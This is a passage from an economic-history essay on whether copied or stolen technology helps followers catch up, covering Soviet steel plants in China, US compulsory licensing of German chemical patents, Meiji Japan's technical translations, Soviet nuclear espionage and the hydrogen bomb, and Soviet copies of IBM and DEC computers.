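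East German managers also had unusual incentives. Hipp and colleagues note that the state rewarded them for meeting output targets, so they had reason to avoid inventions that might interrupt production. A firm facing competitors might have gained more from the same secrets. It might also have needed them less, because a follower that can buy licences and machines gains less from stealing. The data give only limited support to the second point, since spying was about as useful in sectors with better access to imports as in those with worse access.

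Glitz and Meyersson found no effect of the spying on West German productivity, but West German firms hardly competed with East German ones. They think the result could differ in an integrated market, where the thief's products compete with the victim's.

Sector averages also don't show what happened inside each factory. Macrakis welcomed the study, and in Georgia Tech's *Cold War Espionage Paid Off* (2017) she says the next step is to examine how individual firms, which often requested specific secrets, integrated the stolen technology.

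## Natural experiments: machines with and without the knowledge to use them

East German planners and spies chose which industries received stolen secrets, so the Stasi study had to correct for their choices. Most evidence on copying has this problem, because capable followers may obtain more foreign technology and also innovate more, whether or not the technology helps them. In a natural experiment, chance or law determines who gets the technology, so its effect is easier to isolate. Studies of Chinese steel, American chemicals and Japanese manufacturing come close to natural experiments, though the Japanese case is the least like one.

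### Soviet steel plants in China

In the 1950s the Soviet Union agreed to help China build the "156 Projects", groups of large factories meant to duplicate Soviet ones. The two governments eventually approved 139, worth about 46% of China's GDP in 1949. Each plant was supposed to get Soviet machinery and Soviet experts, who would spend about three years training its engineers, supervisors and technicians. Giorcelli and Li (2026), in *Technology Transfer and Early Industrial Development*, followed the programme's 304 steel plants for four decades.

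Deliveries ran late. Soviet factories lacked capacity, fires and railway accidents destroyed equipment meant for China, and interpreters took longer than expected to learn Chinese. The plants started up with old Chinese equipment while they waited. In July 1960, as the alliance broke down, the Soviet Union suddenly withdrew its experts and stopped the shipments. By then 98 plants had received machinery and training, 91 had received only machinery, and 115 had received neither.

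Accidents could decide which group a plant ended up in. Plants at Baotou, Tangshan and Taiyuan were meant to copy the same blast furnace plant in Volgograd. Baotou and Tangshan received their furnaces, but a fire destroyed the one for Taiyuan. Soviet experts trained workers at Baotou but had to go home before they could visit Tangshan. Gardner Clark, a specialist in the Chinese steel industry, toured the plants in the early 1960s and found high-quality steel at Baotou. At Tangshan he saw a modern plant whose workers copied Soviet designs "without thinking" and scrapped an enormous amount of steel. Taiyuan was still using its old equipment.

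The three groups had similar output, productivity and staff in the year before their transfers were due, and their output had followed similar trends for five years. Giorcelli and Li therefore attribute later differences to what each group received.

Machinery alone made little difference for the first two years. After seven years, machinery-only plants produced 12% more steel than plants with neither machinery nor training, but this lead then shrank and was no longer statistically significant after 20 years. Trained plants produced 7.9% more than machinery-only plants after two years, 19.1% more after 20 and 48.7% more after 40. Their productivity advantage grew almost as much, to 46.4%.

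The trained plants' lead kept compounding at about 1% a year long after Soviet help had stopped. But training may not explain all of the later growth. Most of the second 20 years fell after 1978, when China began to open to foreign trade and give plants more freedom, so good plants could make more of their advantages.

Soviet experts taught a sampling method that cut the time to test the chemistry of molten iron from 50 minutes to two, so workers could correct problems during production. They also taught preventive maintenance and encouraged plants to set up research laboratories. This training mattered when the Soviet machinery became obsolete in the late 1960s, because China could import very little and plants had to rely on Chinese replacements. The next table compares trained plants with plants that received only machinery. Its first two rows give the percentage-point difference in the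 share of plants using a technology.

| Difference between trained and machinery-only plants | After 5 years | After 10 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic oxygen process, which blows oxygen through molten iron to remove carbon | +25 points | +35 points | +65 points |
| Continuous casting, which replaces pouring steel into separate moulds | +2 points (not significant) | +27 points | +78 points |
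| Steel scrapped for low quality | −7% | −14% | −16% |
| Engineers and production supervisors | +3% | +5% | +7% |

On all four measures, machinery-only plants did no better than plants that had received neither machinery nor training. Although they owned advanced foreign machines, their engineers had not learned how to develop or adopt the successors to those machines. When imports became available after 1978, trained plants bought less foreign replacement machinery than machinery-only plants did, and exported 34% more steel to the West.

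Know-how also spread to other factories. Giorcelli and Li found that suppliers and customers of trained plants became 19% more productive than those of machinery-only plants. Trained plants ran courses for engineers from related plants, which may explain the difference.

The main weakness is the data, which come from a command economy where managers had reasons to exaggerate their output. Giorcelli and Li reply that the steel industry's association compiled the reports for internal use, that other firms in the industry checked them, and that separate ministry records show the same pattern of new technology. The study also can't show what know-how does without machinery, since no plant received training alone. Because it compares Chinese plants with each other, it also doesn't show how far any of them closed the gap with the best foreign steelmakers.

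### German chemical patents in the United States

German firms received 70% of American patents for synthetic organic compounds between 1900 and 1910. In 1917 the Trading with the Enemy Act allowed American firms to use enemy-owned patents that would help the war effort, and a year later Congress extended it to confiscate all enemy-owned patents. The Chemical Foundation then licensed them to American firms, mostly between 1919 and 1922. Moser and Voena (2012), in *Compulsory Licensing*, asked whether this cheap access to foreign inventions encouraged or discouraged American invention.

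They used the Patent Office's division of the relevant chemical fields into 7,248 narrow subclasses. In 336 of these, an American firm had licensed at least one enemy patent. They measured how much American patenting changed after 1918 in the licensed subclasses and subtracted the change in the others. This removes the effect of anything that influenced the whole industry equally, such as tariffs or better training for chemists.

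Licensed subclasses gained an extra 0.151 American patents a year, about a quarter of the average of 0.619 per subclass. Moser and Voena put the overall increase at about 20%. The gain first became statistically significant in patents granted in 1927, reached its full size in the early 1930s and lasted through the decade. Allowing for the two or three years between application and grant, the full effect came six to nine years after most of the licences.

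One reason for the delay was that the patents were incomplete. The German company BASF had patented the Haber–Bosch process for making ammonia with precise details of the apparatus, temperatures and pressures, but few about the catalysts. American firms took nearly a decade to replicate the process. The chemical company Du Pont's first indigo dye came out green.

Even patents and machines together were not enough. The Winthrop Chemical Company acquired both from the German firm Bayer, but couldn't work out how to make the 63 drugs it was supposed to sell. The former German supervisors were in jail or had been deported, and nobody else knew how to run the machines.

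American firms seem to have gained the missing know-how partly by making the products. When Du Pont held an extra licence, about four times as many additional Du Pont patents followed as when another firm held one. That comparison is only suggestive, because Du Pont chose its licences and may have picked subjects it was already researching.

The same difficulty is the main weakness of the whole study. The law determined which patents were available, but firms chose which to license, and they favoured fields where American inventors were weak. When Moser and Voena based their estimate on the patents available in each subclass instead of those that firms chose, the effect per licence rose from 0.072 extra patents a year to 0.306, so the firms' choices probably don't explain the gain. French inventors, who could not get licences, showed no similar increase in the same subclasses. But the size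 of the effect is uncertain. Many patents belong to several subclasses, and when Moser and Voena kept only primary subclasses, the gain from having any licence fell to 8% and was no longer statistically significant, although the effect of each additional licence still was.

In East Germany, by contrast, patenting fell in the industries that received more stolen information. One possible reason for the difference is that the United States seized German patents only once, so American firms could not count on another batch. German competitors had also returned to the American market by 1921, which gave American firms a reason to keep improving their products.

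The seizure does not appear to have discouraged the Germans either. American firms licensed 1,246 of 4,706 confiscated German patents, according to *Does Compulsory Licensing Discourage Invention*, a summary, published by the Cato Institute, of research by Baten, Bianchi and Moser. They found that licensing was associated with a 28% increase in invention in Germany. They also report that war-related demands had made the licensed fields negatively selected, which suggests that the increase did not come only from American firms choosing promising fields. A follower's own research can therefore increase without narrowing the gap, since the leader may speed up too.

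### Technical books in Meiji Japan

Books can pass on some know-how, but only to people who can read the language. Juhász, Sakabe and Weinstein (2025), in *Codification, Technology Absorption, and the Globalization of the Industrial Revolution*, searched library catalogues in 33 languages and found that 84% of the technical books available in 1870 were in English, French, German or Italian, while only 71 books were in Arabic.

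Japanese readers had few technical books in 1870 either, and their language lacked words for much of what foreign books described. Government translators built new words from Chinese characters, such as *denshin* ("electric message") for the telegraph. The government produced dictionaries so that translators would use the same terms, and it employed about three-quarters of the people who translated technical books between 1870 and 1885. By 1890 only English and French had more technical books than Japanese.

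Japanese exports shifted toward manufactured goods at about the same time. These goods made up about a quarter of exports until 1883, 25 years after Japan opened to Western trade, and about 60% by 1896.

To test whether the books mattered, Juhász and colleagues estimated how much each industry could learn from British technology. They compared the words in English manuals for that industry with the words in summaries of British patents from 1780 to 1852. If P and M are lists of word frequencies in the patents and the manuals, with extra weight for distinctive words, the score is:

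(P · M) / (‖P‖ ‖M‖)

The score is 0 if the texts share no words and 1 if they use the same words in the same proportions. Textile yarn scored highest, at 0.146, while lead scored 0.007. Because the score uses only English-language texts, it does not depend on which industries Japanese translators favoured.

They then compared export growth by industry in 37 countries and colonies between the early 1880s and about 1910. In Japan, exports grew 12 percentage points a year faster in industries that scored one standard deviation higher, and productivity grew 1.2 points faster. In the rest of the world, exports grew 3 points more slowly on average in higher-scoring industries. Before 1890, Japan's exports had also been shifting away from these industries, much like those of the rest of Asia.

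Juhász and colleagues argue that other poor countries did not gain because nobody there paid for the translation. A private translator could not stop others from paraphrasing the work, so publishers had little reason to fund it. China's government could not easily have funded it either, since by 1884 it collected only about an eighth as much tax per person as Japan's. Chinese firms had modern textile and weaving mills, but by 1910 these produced only 79% and 66% as much per unit of capital as British mills, while Japan's produced 96% and 98% as much.

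This study's weakness is that the Japanese government chose to translate and also made many other changes. It hired 2,400 foreign instructors and advisers, sent students abroad, made elementary schooling compulsory and set up an engineering college. Juhász and colleagues point out that most reforms were in place by 1875, too early to explain a sudden change in the 1880s. That is a good answer for tax or banking reform but a weaker one for education, because children who started school in the 1870s would have reached working age at about the right time. Growing industries may also have created demand for technical books.

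The comparison with Western countries adds only limited support. The link between an industry's score and its export growth was 7.8 points stronger in regions where people spoke one of the four main technical languages than in other foreign regions. But the link in those other regions was −7.0 points, so it was only 0.8 points in the Western group. The change within Japan is therefore the better evidence.

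### How far the results apply to theft

All three cases concern lawful or compelled transfer. The Soviet Union sent machines and teachers to an ally, American law gave firms permission to use German patents, and Japan openly bought books and hired instructors. A Japanese purchasing agent had advised shipping back a live machine, meaning a foreign instructor, along with the "dead machine". A thief can seldom arrange for the owner's staff to come and teach, so Winthrop and the steel plants that received only machinery are closer to a thief's position than the plants that also received training.

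The Chinese and American results both show that a product without know-how brings little lasting benefit, but they differ on whether a follower can acquire the know-how on its own. American chemical firms did so within about a decade, while the Chinese steel plants that received only machinery showed no sign of doing so after 20 years. The most likely explanation is absorptive capacity. The United States already had trained chemists and firms with research staff, whereas in Chinese factories in 1957, fewer than 35% of engineering and technical staff had any education beyond technical middle school. China's isolation may also have made it harder for the plants to make up for the training they had missed.

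The Japanese case suggests that what a thief takes matters too. Manuals, designs and training materials may be worth more than another copy of the product, provided that the thief's engineers can understand them. But Japan also paid for thousands of person-years of work by foreign instructors and advisers, so its success does not show that documents alone would have been enough.

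## Archival history: espionage and the Soviet nuclear programme

The Soviet nuclear programme shows how far a follower can get with stolen documents and its own scientists, since no American engineer came to the Soviet Union to explain the atomic bomb. In August 1949, the Soviet Union tested a copy of the plutonium bomb that the United States had dropped on Nagasaki. In 1955, it tested a hydrogen bomb whose central idea Soviet physicists probably worked out themselves.

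### What the spies could and could not deliver

In July 1941 a British government committee called MAUD concluded that 25 pounds of highly enriched uranium would make a bomb. The committee's report reached Moscow by October, through the British spy John Cairncross. In the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018), the Stanford historian David Holloway says nobody acted on it because the German army was approaching Moscow and Lavrenty Beria, who ran the secret police, suspected a trap. Stalin ordered a small uranium project only in September 1942. Its scientific head, Igor Kurchatov, read the report that autumn and told his superiors that a bomb was much more feasible than Soviet physicists had thought.

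The most valuable material came from Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist in the British team at Los Alamos. Soviet scientists had no plutonium to study, and Fuchs told them that its atoms sometimes split spontaneously. This releases neutrons that would set off a slowly assembled bomb too early. Los Alamos solved the problem with implosion, in which ordinary explosives squeeze the plutonium very quickly from all sides. Fuchs supplied a sketch of the bomb with its components and important dimensions, according to Carnegie Quarterly's *Stalin & the Bomb* (1995), an account of Holloway's book. Theodore Hall and David Greenglass, who also worked at Los Alamos, gave the Soviet Union further information on implosion. In all, Soviet spies collected about 10,000 pages of technical material.

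Kurchatov wrote that espionage had allowed his team "to bypass many very labor-intensive phases of working out the problem". But he could not tell most of the team where the answers came from. He suggested promising lines of research at meetings, and other physicists then did the work independently. Many of them believed another Soviet group was studying the same problems. This secrecy wasted some effort, but it also led Soviet physicists to learn how to get the results themselves.

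Documents could not supply most of what a bomb programme needs. *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* (Dennis, 2013) lists enriched uranium or plutonium, processing plants, specialists in materials and electronics, money, and institutions able to manage large construction projects. In August 1945 Soviet leaders did not know where they would find enough uranium ore.

### From stolen design to working bomb

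The destruction of Hiroshima persuaded Stalin to make the atomic bomb the state's highest priority, which four years of intelligence reports had not done. He did so on 20 August 1945, two weeks after the bombing. "Ask for whatever you like," he told Kurchatov. In May, Kurchatov and Beria had asked for only about 400 more people for Kurchatov's laboratory. By 1951 the programme employed more than 600,000 people, including about 200,000 who mined uranium in Eastern Europe, mostly in East Germany. Only about 100,000 worked in the weapons laboratory and in the plants that produced plutonium and enriched uranium.

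Uranium was the first obstacle. In occupied Germany, Soviet scientists found a hidden store of 100 tons of uranium oxide. Kurchatov said it saved a year in building an experimental reactor, which started up in December 1946. Engineers also had to learn to make very pure graphite and uranium metal for larger reactors. The first plutonium production reactor began operating in mid-1948, and the first plutonium metal followed in mid-1949, according to *Soviet atomic bomb project*, an encyclopedia article. Kurchatov had originally promised a bomb in 1947, but trouble with the reactor and with producing plutonium added to the delays.

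The test took place on 29 August 1949 at Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, with a force equal to 22,000 tons of TNT. According to the Nuclear Weapon Archive, Beria insisted on an exact copy of the American design. Yuli Khariton, who led the design work, told Holloway that he and Kurchatov chose to copy because they were under pressure to finish quickly. Both accounts may be true. Wellerstein and Geist (2017), in *The secret of the Soviet hydrogen bomb*, follow the historian Michael Gordin in calling the result a "Sovietized" copy, so it probably differed from the original in some details.

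Beria had good reason to want a design that had already worked, because he knew no physics and did not trust his scientists. When Kurchatov's team started the experimental reactor, Beria asked how he could be sure it was running. After the 1949 test, he drove to see a physicist who had watched the 1946 American tests and asked whether the explosion looked the same. Copying also protected the scientists, who feared prison or execution if the test failed.

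Soviet designers had a lighter bomb of their own but put it aside until the copy had worked. In 1951 they tested an improved bomb that weighed half as much as the Nagasaki design and was twice as powerful, according to the history blog Weapons and Warfare. The decision to copy was therefore a way to avoid risk and is weak evidence of how well Soviet engineers could design.

### How much time the theft saved

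Historians usually estimate that espionage saved the Soviet programme one to two years. Carnegie Quarterly gives 1951 or 1952 as the best estimate of when the Soviet Union could have built a bomb without intelligence, which implies a saving of roughly two to three years. Some Russian accounts put the saving at a year at most.

The estimates are this low because a design is useless without plutonium. Soviet engineers had no plutonium metal until mid-1949, and they tested the bomb within a few months of getting it. They could have worked out their own design during the years they spent finding uranium and building reactors. The theft therefore saved only the time they would still have needed for the design after the plutonium was ready, plus any time it saved in producing the plutonium. They successfully tested their own design in 1951, which fits an estimate of about two years, though by then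 they had learned from building the copy.

The theft also didn't make the work quick. In their study of nuclear weapons, MacKenzie and Spinardi found that both the Soviet Union and Britain took longer to copy the plutonium bomb than the United States had taken to create it. Los Alamos opened in the spring of 1943 and tested its bomb in July 1945, a little over two years later. The Soviet equivalent opened in the spring of 1946 and took more than three years to test its own. Britain decided to build a bomb in January 1947 but didn't test one until October 1952, even though several of its scientists, including Fuchs, had worked at Los Alamos.

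They attribute much of the difficulty to tacit knowledge. The Soviet delay is only partial evidence for this, because a shortage of plutonium would have held up the test even if the engineers had understood everything. The British delay is better evidence of the value of experienced people, but Britain also spent far less on its programme than the United States had.

### The hydrogen bomb as a test of compounding

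The Soviet hydrogen bomb comes close to showing what the programme could do after it lost its main source. Fuchs left Los Alamos in 1946 and confessed in January 1950, before anyone in the United States knew how to build a hydrogen bomb. If copying had only taught Soviet engineers to reproduce one American bomb, they should have struggled once spies could no longer supply the next design.

The American hydrogen bomb plans that Fuchs passed on were for a design that would not work. The physicist Edward Teller's "Super" was a long cylinder of liquid deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. A fission bomb at one end was supposed to start a fusion reaction that would spread along the cylinder. American calculations in 1950 showed that starting the reaction would take huge amounts of tritium, a rarer form of hydrogen. A reactor could make about 70 kilograms of plutonium with the neutrons needed for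 one kilogram of tritium. Even if the reaction started, the deuterium would probably lose heat faster than it produced it.

In *The H-Bomb*, Hirsch and Mathews (1990) published a 1952 memo by Hans Bethe, who had led the theoretical division at Los Alamos. Bethe argued that a Soviet programme based on Fuchs's information must have led to the same failure. The Soviet archives largely support him. Soviet scientists called the Super the Tube. A team under Yakov Zel'dovich studied it from 1946, several institutes joined in, and they abandoned it only at the end of 1953.

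Yet the same documents indirectly helped the Soviet programme. Goncharov's *Beginnings of the Soviet H-Bomb Program* (1996) describes how Fuchs handed over new material in London in March 1948, and how the Soviet government responded by setting up a second team, under the physicist Igor Tamm, to check Zel'dovich's calculations. The new team had no access to the stolen documents. That autumn one of its members, Andrei Sakharov, thought of surrounding a fission bomb with alternating layers of uranium and fusion fuel. Vitaly Ginzburg, also in Tamm's team, then suggested using lithium-6 deuteride as the fuel, a solid that produces tritium as the bomb explodes.

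The team with the stolen plans therefore spent years on a dead end, while the team without them produced the first useful design. The comparison is imperfect because Tamm's team also benefited from espionage. It started from Zel'dovich's results, would not have existed without Fuchs's material, and used stolen measurements. In April 1949 officials sent Tamm data on the reaction between deuterium and tritium without saying where it came from. The data showed that this reaction was many tens of times more likely than the one between deuterium nuclei, which made Ginzburg's fuel far more attractive. The American journal *Physical Review* had published similar data 12 days earlier, so spying was no longer necessary for this purpose.

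The copied atomic bomb also contributed to the new design. Sakharov first visited the weapons laboratory in June 1949 and saw how the copy worked. Goncharov reports that the visit encouraged Tamm's team to concentrate on a layered sphere compressed by ordinary explosives, the method of compression used in the Nagasaki bomb. The layered bomb fitted into the casing of the first Soviet atomic bomb. This is the clearest sign of compounding in the programme, because engineers used what they had learned from a copy to make something the United States had considered but never built.

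The layered bomb exploded on 12 August 1953 with a force of 400 kilotons, about 20 times that of the Nagasaki bomb. Only about a fifth of its energy came from fusion, and American experts called it a boosted fission weapon. Its designers hoped to exceed a megaton, but ordinary explosives could not compress a larger sphere enough to use the expensive materials efficiently.

The United States had already solved that problem. In 1951 Teller and Stanislaw Ulam proposed a two-stage bomb, in which radiation from a fission bomb compresses a second charge containing the fusion fuel. Mike, an American test of this design in November 1952, released more than 10 megatons. Soviet physicists found the same principle in March and April 1954, and on 22 November 1955 they tested a two-stage bomb of 1.6 megatons. They had halved its power to protect people living nearby.

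| Milestone | United States | Soviet Union | Soviet lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | July 1945 | August 1949 | 4 years |
| Two-stage hydrogen device | November 1952 | November 1955 | 3 years |
| Two-stage bomb with solid lithium fuel | March 1954 | November 1955 | 20 months |
| Hydrogen bomb dropped from an aircraft | 1956 | November 1955 | None; the Soviet Union was first |

The last two rows favour the Soviet Union because its engineers had already made lithium-6 deuteride for the layered bomb. Goncharov concludes in *The Race Accelerates* that by 1955 the Soviet Union was level with the United States and ahead in some respects. He helped design the 1955 bomb and had reason to be proud of it, and being first to drop such a bomb from an aircraft is a narrow lead. But the dates do show that the Soviet Union was closing the gap, which it would not have done if it had kept copying four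 years behind.

### Where the two-stage idea came from

The Soviet two-stage bomb counts as evidence of compounding only if Soviet physicists did not steal the two-stage idea. Teller feared that Fuchs had told them about using radiation to compress fusion fuel, which Los Alamos had discussed in 1946. Fuchs told the FBI he had not, but the archives show that he had. According to Holloway's *New Light on Early Soviet Bomb Secrets*, Soviet scientists did not understand the importance of this information at the time, and neither did Teller and Ulam until about March 1951.

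In Fuchs's documents, radiation appeared only as part of a proposed device to ignite the Super. In December 1950 Khariton reported that his scientists preferred a simpler igniter that used a shock wave, and they never analysed Fuchs's version. In January 1954 Zel'dovich and Sakharov sketched a bomb with two stages in one heavy casing, but expected hot gases to do the compressing and left radiation out of their calculation. They would hardly have made that mistake if they had understood the document Zel'dovich had read in 1948.

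Hirsch and Mathews suggested another way Soviet scientists might have learned that compression was the key: by analysing debris from the Mike test. The explosion of a compressed fusion charge leaves unusual heavy elements in the fallout, which a good laboratory might be able to interpret. Bethe thought this was probably what had happened, and recalled British scientists telling him that they themselves had learned the principle from Soviet debris. The three years between Mike and the 1955 Soviet test also seemed about right for this explanation. But Hirsch and Mathews acknowledged that they did not know whether Soviet scientists had used the debris.

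Documents released later count against this theory. In 1953 Soviet officials were not certain that Mike had been a hydrogen bomb and did not know how powerful it had been. Soviet aircraft were collecting debris by the time of the next large American test, Bravo, on 1 March 1954. Holloway told the Atomic Heritage Foundation that Soviet scientists could tell from the debris that the explosion was thermonuclear, but that they did not work out the bomb's design.

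A few authors have argued that an unidentified spy must have supplied the secret. Wellerstein and Geist reply that nothing in the declassified papers suggests such a source, and that the security services would probably have publicised one to discredit Sakharov after he became a dissident. The best evidence is a letter that Kurchatov, Khariton and others sent to the Soviet leadership shortly before the 1955 test. They wrote that they did not know whether the Americans had found the same principle, but thought it likely from the size of the American explosions. Kurchatov and Khariton had seen the intelligence on American bombs and had no obvious reason to mislead their leaders.

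The discovery was therefore probably independent, but the American Bravo test had still made it easier by showing that a very powerful hydrogen bomb was possible. Soviet physicists had just given up on the Tube and knew that a single layered bomb could not be so powerful, which left a two-stage design. A follower can learn a good deal from the leader's success without stealing anything, because that success shows that the problem can be solved.

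### Why the programme did not become dependent

Soviet physics was strong before the spying began. In 1941 Zel'dovich and Khariton calculated that a bomb would need about 10 kilograms of uranium-235, using a published paper by the physicist Rudolf Peierls, whose work was also the basis of the British programme. *Soviet scientists speak out* (1993) reports that Khariton and a colleague, Yuri Smirnov, pointed to this pre-war research when they rejected the view that Soviet scientists deserved little credit for the first bomb. They were defending their own reputations, but the calculation supports them. It also means that the theft cannot fully explain what the same physicists did later.

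The Soviet government kept paying for research while its spies were delivering designs. It supported Tamm's team as well as Zel'dovich's, and built the mines, reactors and lithium plants that each new weapon needed. East German industry, where theft seems to have displaced some research, had to divide limited money among many products, whereas the Soviet Union could give one programme almost anything. Doing so imposed great hardship on a country that had just lost some 26 million people in the war.

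The Soviet goal also suited copying. In the catch-up model, stolen technology becomes less useful as the leader moves on, but a bomb that could destroy a city in 1945 could still destroy one in 1949, so copying an old design was enough to end the American monopoly. East Germany's memory chip, by contrast, had to compete with newer chips almost as soon as the samples were ready.

The race continued after the Soviet Union crossed that threshold. Holloway doubts that Stalin felt secure after 1949, and the Soviet stockpile was still only about a tenth the size of the American one in the mid-1950s. The hydrogen bomb then became another threshold. But these steps came years apart, so Soviet engineers had time to master one weapon before they needed the next.

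## Archival history: Soviet copies of IBM and DEC computers

Stalin gave the nuclear programme almost anything its leaders asked for, and it needed only a few working designs. Computers were a lower priority for Soviet funding, yet by the 1960s planners wanted thousands of them for ordinary offices and factories. From the end of that decade, the Soviet Union and its allies copied designs from the American companies IBM and Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC). A decree that became available to researchers in 2025 only partly supports the common view that this copying caused the decline of Soviet computing.

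### Soviet computers before the copies

The Soviet Union ran its first stored-program computer in 1951 and two years later became the third country to produce a computer in series. The introduction to Malinovsky's *Pioneers of Soviet Computing* (2010) calls the early designs original, but adds that the industry always lagged behind those of the United States and Europe. One reason was the lack of a large punched-card industry. Goodman points out that American makers of office machines already had salesmen, service staff and business customers when computers arrived, whereas Soviet engineers built computers mainly for scientific calculation.

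The BESM-6 was the best Soviet computer of the 1960s. Until 1973 its processor was at least ten times as powerful as that of any other Soviet computer in series production. It was about as fast as the American CDC 3600 but much less powerful than the CDC 6600, which came out in 1963–64. Slow memory and unreliable peripherals (the devices that store data and move it in and out) limited it further.

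The Ural family of compatible machines did even worse than Goodman thought. The factory made only 325, according to Victor Przhijalkovskiy, who became chief designer of the copied IBM machines in 1977 and later wrote *Historic Review on the ES Computers Family*.

Mstislav Keldysh, the president of the Academy of Sciences, reported that the Soviet Union trailed the United States 22-fold in computer production and 65-fold in the computers' power. *The Decree of the Council of Ministers of the USSR* (Bodrova, Kalinov and Krasivskaya, 2025) cites his figures from the archives. The production figure is plausible because the CIA's *Production of Computers in the USSR* (1971) estimated that Soviet factories made about 800 computers in 1970 and American factories about 16,000, a 20-fold gap.

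Soviet computers also could not run one another's programs. Twenty-six institutes and design bureaus worked on computers and their components without common standards. The BESM-6 used six-bit characters and the Minsk-32 used seven-bit ones. Users wrote most of their own software, usually for one machine. In 1969 Anatoly Dorodnitsyn, who chaired the main advisory commission on computing, told officials that the country's software was about where American software had been in 1960.

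### Why the bloc chose IBM's design

IBM announced the System/360 in 1964 as a family of small and large computers that ran the same programs. A railway could track wagons at a small yard on a small model, then move its program and data to a larger model as the yard grew. Soviet planners wanted computers to help manage the whole economy, so they needed a family like this.

In January 1967 Dorodnitsyn's commission recommended IBM's design so that Soviet users could run IBM's software. IBM and its customers had spent several billion dollars and tens of thousands of person-years on that software, and much of it was easy to get. East Germany was already adapting the System/360 and pressed its allies to do the same. Soviet mathematicians also found that IBM programs used one-third to two-thirds as much memory as similar BESM-6 programs.

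In 1969 Bashir Rameev, who had designed the Urals and was now a deputy chief designer of the new family, challenged the choice and proposed switching to computers sold by ICL in Britain and Siemens in West Germany. These were based on RCA's version of the System/360. Przhijalkovskiy writes that the European firms were ready to help, while an American embargo kept IBM from doing so. But work on the IBM version was well advanced. That December, ministers and senior scientists decided to continue with it, and Rameev left the project.

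The bloc thus gave up a chance, though perhaps not a good one, to learn directly from the designs' owners. Such instruction had made a big difference in Chinese steel plants. Vladimir Levin, another deputy chief designer, recalls in *An Essay on forming the Unified System of Electronic Computers* that the government explored licences from ICL and Siemens but did not provide the foreign currency in time. He also thought the designs were so similar that the choice between them mattered little.

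### What copying an instruction set involves

An instruction set is the list of basic operations that a processor can carry out, such as adding two numbers or fetching one from memory, together with a code for each. Every program runs as a series of these codes. Two processors that respond to each code in the same way can run the same program, even if their circuits are different.

Copying at this level relies more on manuals than on hardware. Levin says many Soviet bookshops sold translated IBM manuals. The CIA's *Use of Western Technology in the Ryad Computers of the USSR* (1980) concluded that IBM's technical documents, both public and proprietary, had helped the bloc more than studying actual IBM machines had. None of the copies exactly matched an IBM model in arithmetic and memory.

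Soviet engineers had to design the lower levels of the machines themselves. Many System/360 models carried out each instruction as a series of smaller steps, which IBM stored in a microprogram. IBM had written its microprograms for the speed of its own circuits, so they were practically useless on Soviet chips. The Soviet designers may have tried to use them anyway in the first model, the ES-1020, and the CIA thought this might explain its early failures. Soviet factories also tried to reproduce a series of Texas Instruments chips, but they ran into production problems and had to change the circuits. The CIA estimated that their manufacturing methods were five to seven years behind American ones.

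Operating systems, the programs that manage a computer's memory and devices, were easier to transfer. An East German ES-1040 ran an IBM operating system without changes. Most of the software still needed adapting, which went no faster than IBM's original work. The CIA blamed the slow pace on many small differences in hardware, inexperience in testing large systems, and the low morale of young programmers who found the job tedious. System commands stayed in English, so some operators had to work with a dictionary.

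The bloc's programmers could make IBM's system software work, but they had made no significant improvements to it by 1980. The CIA thought they didn't fully understand why IBM had structured it as it had.

### From the 1967 decree to the last models

On 30 December 1967 the Soviet government issued a secret decree on computing, which included the new Ryad family of computers. Design teams in Minsk, Yerevan and Moscow took on different models. Five allies joined in 1969, and the family became the Unified System, abbreviated ES in Russian. Officials said the programme employed 20,000 scientists and engineers and 300,000 other workers at 70 plants.

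The ES-1020 passed its tests in 1971, but within two months of the first small batch it was back at the Minsk plant for redesign. The larger ES-1050 ran so hot that for long periods some machines barely worked, and the Soviet Union made only 87. Peripherals were the weakest part. In 1973 customers could order only about half of those announced, and most were comparable to IBM's mid-1960s products.

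Planners hoped to have 35,000 Ryad computers running across the Warsaw Pact by 1980, according to *Tales of the Mirror World, Part 2* (2017). By the end of that year, Soviet and Bulgarian factories had made 6,220. East Germany and other allies made more, but probably far too few to reach the target, since the Soviet Union imported only about a hundred East German machines a year.

The first Ryads went into production in 1972, seven years after IBM began delivering the System/360. The next series, Ryad-2, followed IBM's System/370 of 1970–71. Soviet Ryad-2 machines that shipped in late 1979 still lacked the System/370's most important new feature, virtual memory, which lets a program use disk storage as if it were extra main memory. The CIA expected the lag to grow, so that in the late 1980s the bloc would be using computers comparable to Western models of the early 1970s.

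Przhijalkovskiy's account of the 1980s suggests that the CIA was right about the direction. By 1984, large computers from IBM, Fujitsu and Hitachi used gate arrays, dense chips that a computer maker can adapt to its own design. The first Soviet mainframe built with such chips, the ES-1087, was ready only in 1988, and the Penza plant that was supposed to produce it refused to do so. Three other models were meant to follow IBM's next extension of its architecture. Soviet engineers knew what that extension was, but the models hardly got beyond the planning stage because, with the chips available, the machines would have been too large and unreliable and would have used too much power.

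A Polish machine had already shown how much the chips mattered. In 1974 engineers in Wrocław finished the ES-1032, which had the same instruction set as the other Ryads but used chips from Texas Instruments. Its processor, memory and data channels fitted into one cabinet, while comparable Soviet models needed three. The poor quality of the Soviet machines therefore can't be blamed mainly on IBM's instruction set. Soviet rules forbade foreign components that had no Soviet equivalent, and officials argued fiercely before admitting the ES-1032 to the Ryad family.

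### The DEC copies

Minicomputers were smaller and cheaper than mainframes, and many controlled factory equipment or ran laboratory experiments. Levin writes that Soviet officials took little notice of them until DEC's PDP-11 appeared in 1970. In 1974 the bloc extended its joint programme to small computers and chose the PDP-11 as the main model for a series called SM. Some SM machines followed designs by another American company, Hewlett-Packard.

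*SM EVM Control Computer Development*, a history of the institute that developed the SM computers, credits them with providing the technical basis for automation in many Soviet industries. The Soviet electronics ministry had its own PDP-11 copies, called Elektronika. Alexey Pajitnov wrote Tetris on one of these, the Elektronika-60, so a copied computer could support original software.

Following IBM's pattern sometimes made it harder to use the DEC copies well. Levin recalls that networks combining SM-4 minicomputers with large ES machines were much more practical than networks of ES machines alone. But the institute in charge of the ES series showed no interest in the combined networks, because they did not fit the IBM software it was adapting.

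DEC introduced the PDP-11's more powerful successor, the VAX, in 1977. The SM-1700, a Soviet machine that could run VAX software, reached production about ten years later. By then Soviet ministries were also arguing about which American design to follow for personal computers. The electronics ministry wanted to base them on the PDP-11, but in January 1986 the government ordered about a million IBM-compatible PCs.

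The Minsk designers produced 12 types of PC, and the Minsk factory made 115,780 machines between 1986 and 1997. Soviet industry could supply only an early kind of Intel-compatible processor, so Minsk depended on foreign processors for its more powerful models and could not make those models until after 1990, when it could buy the processors abroad.

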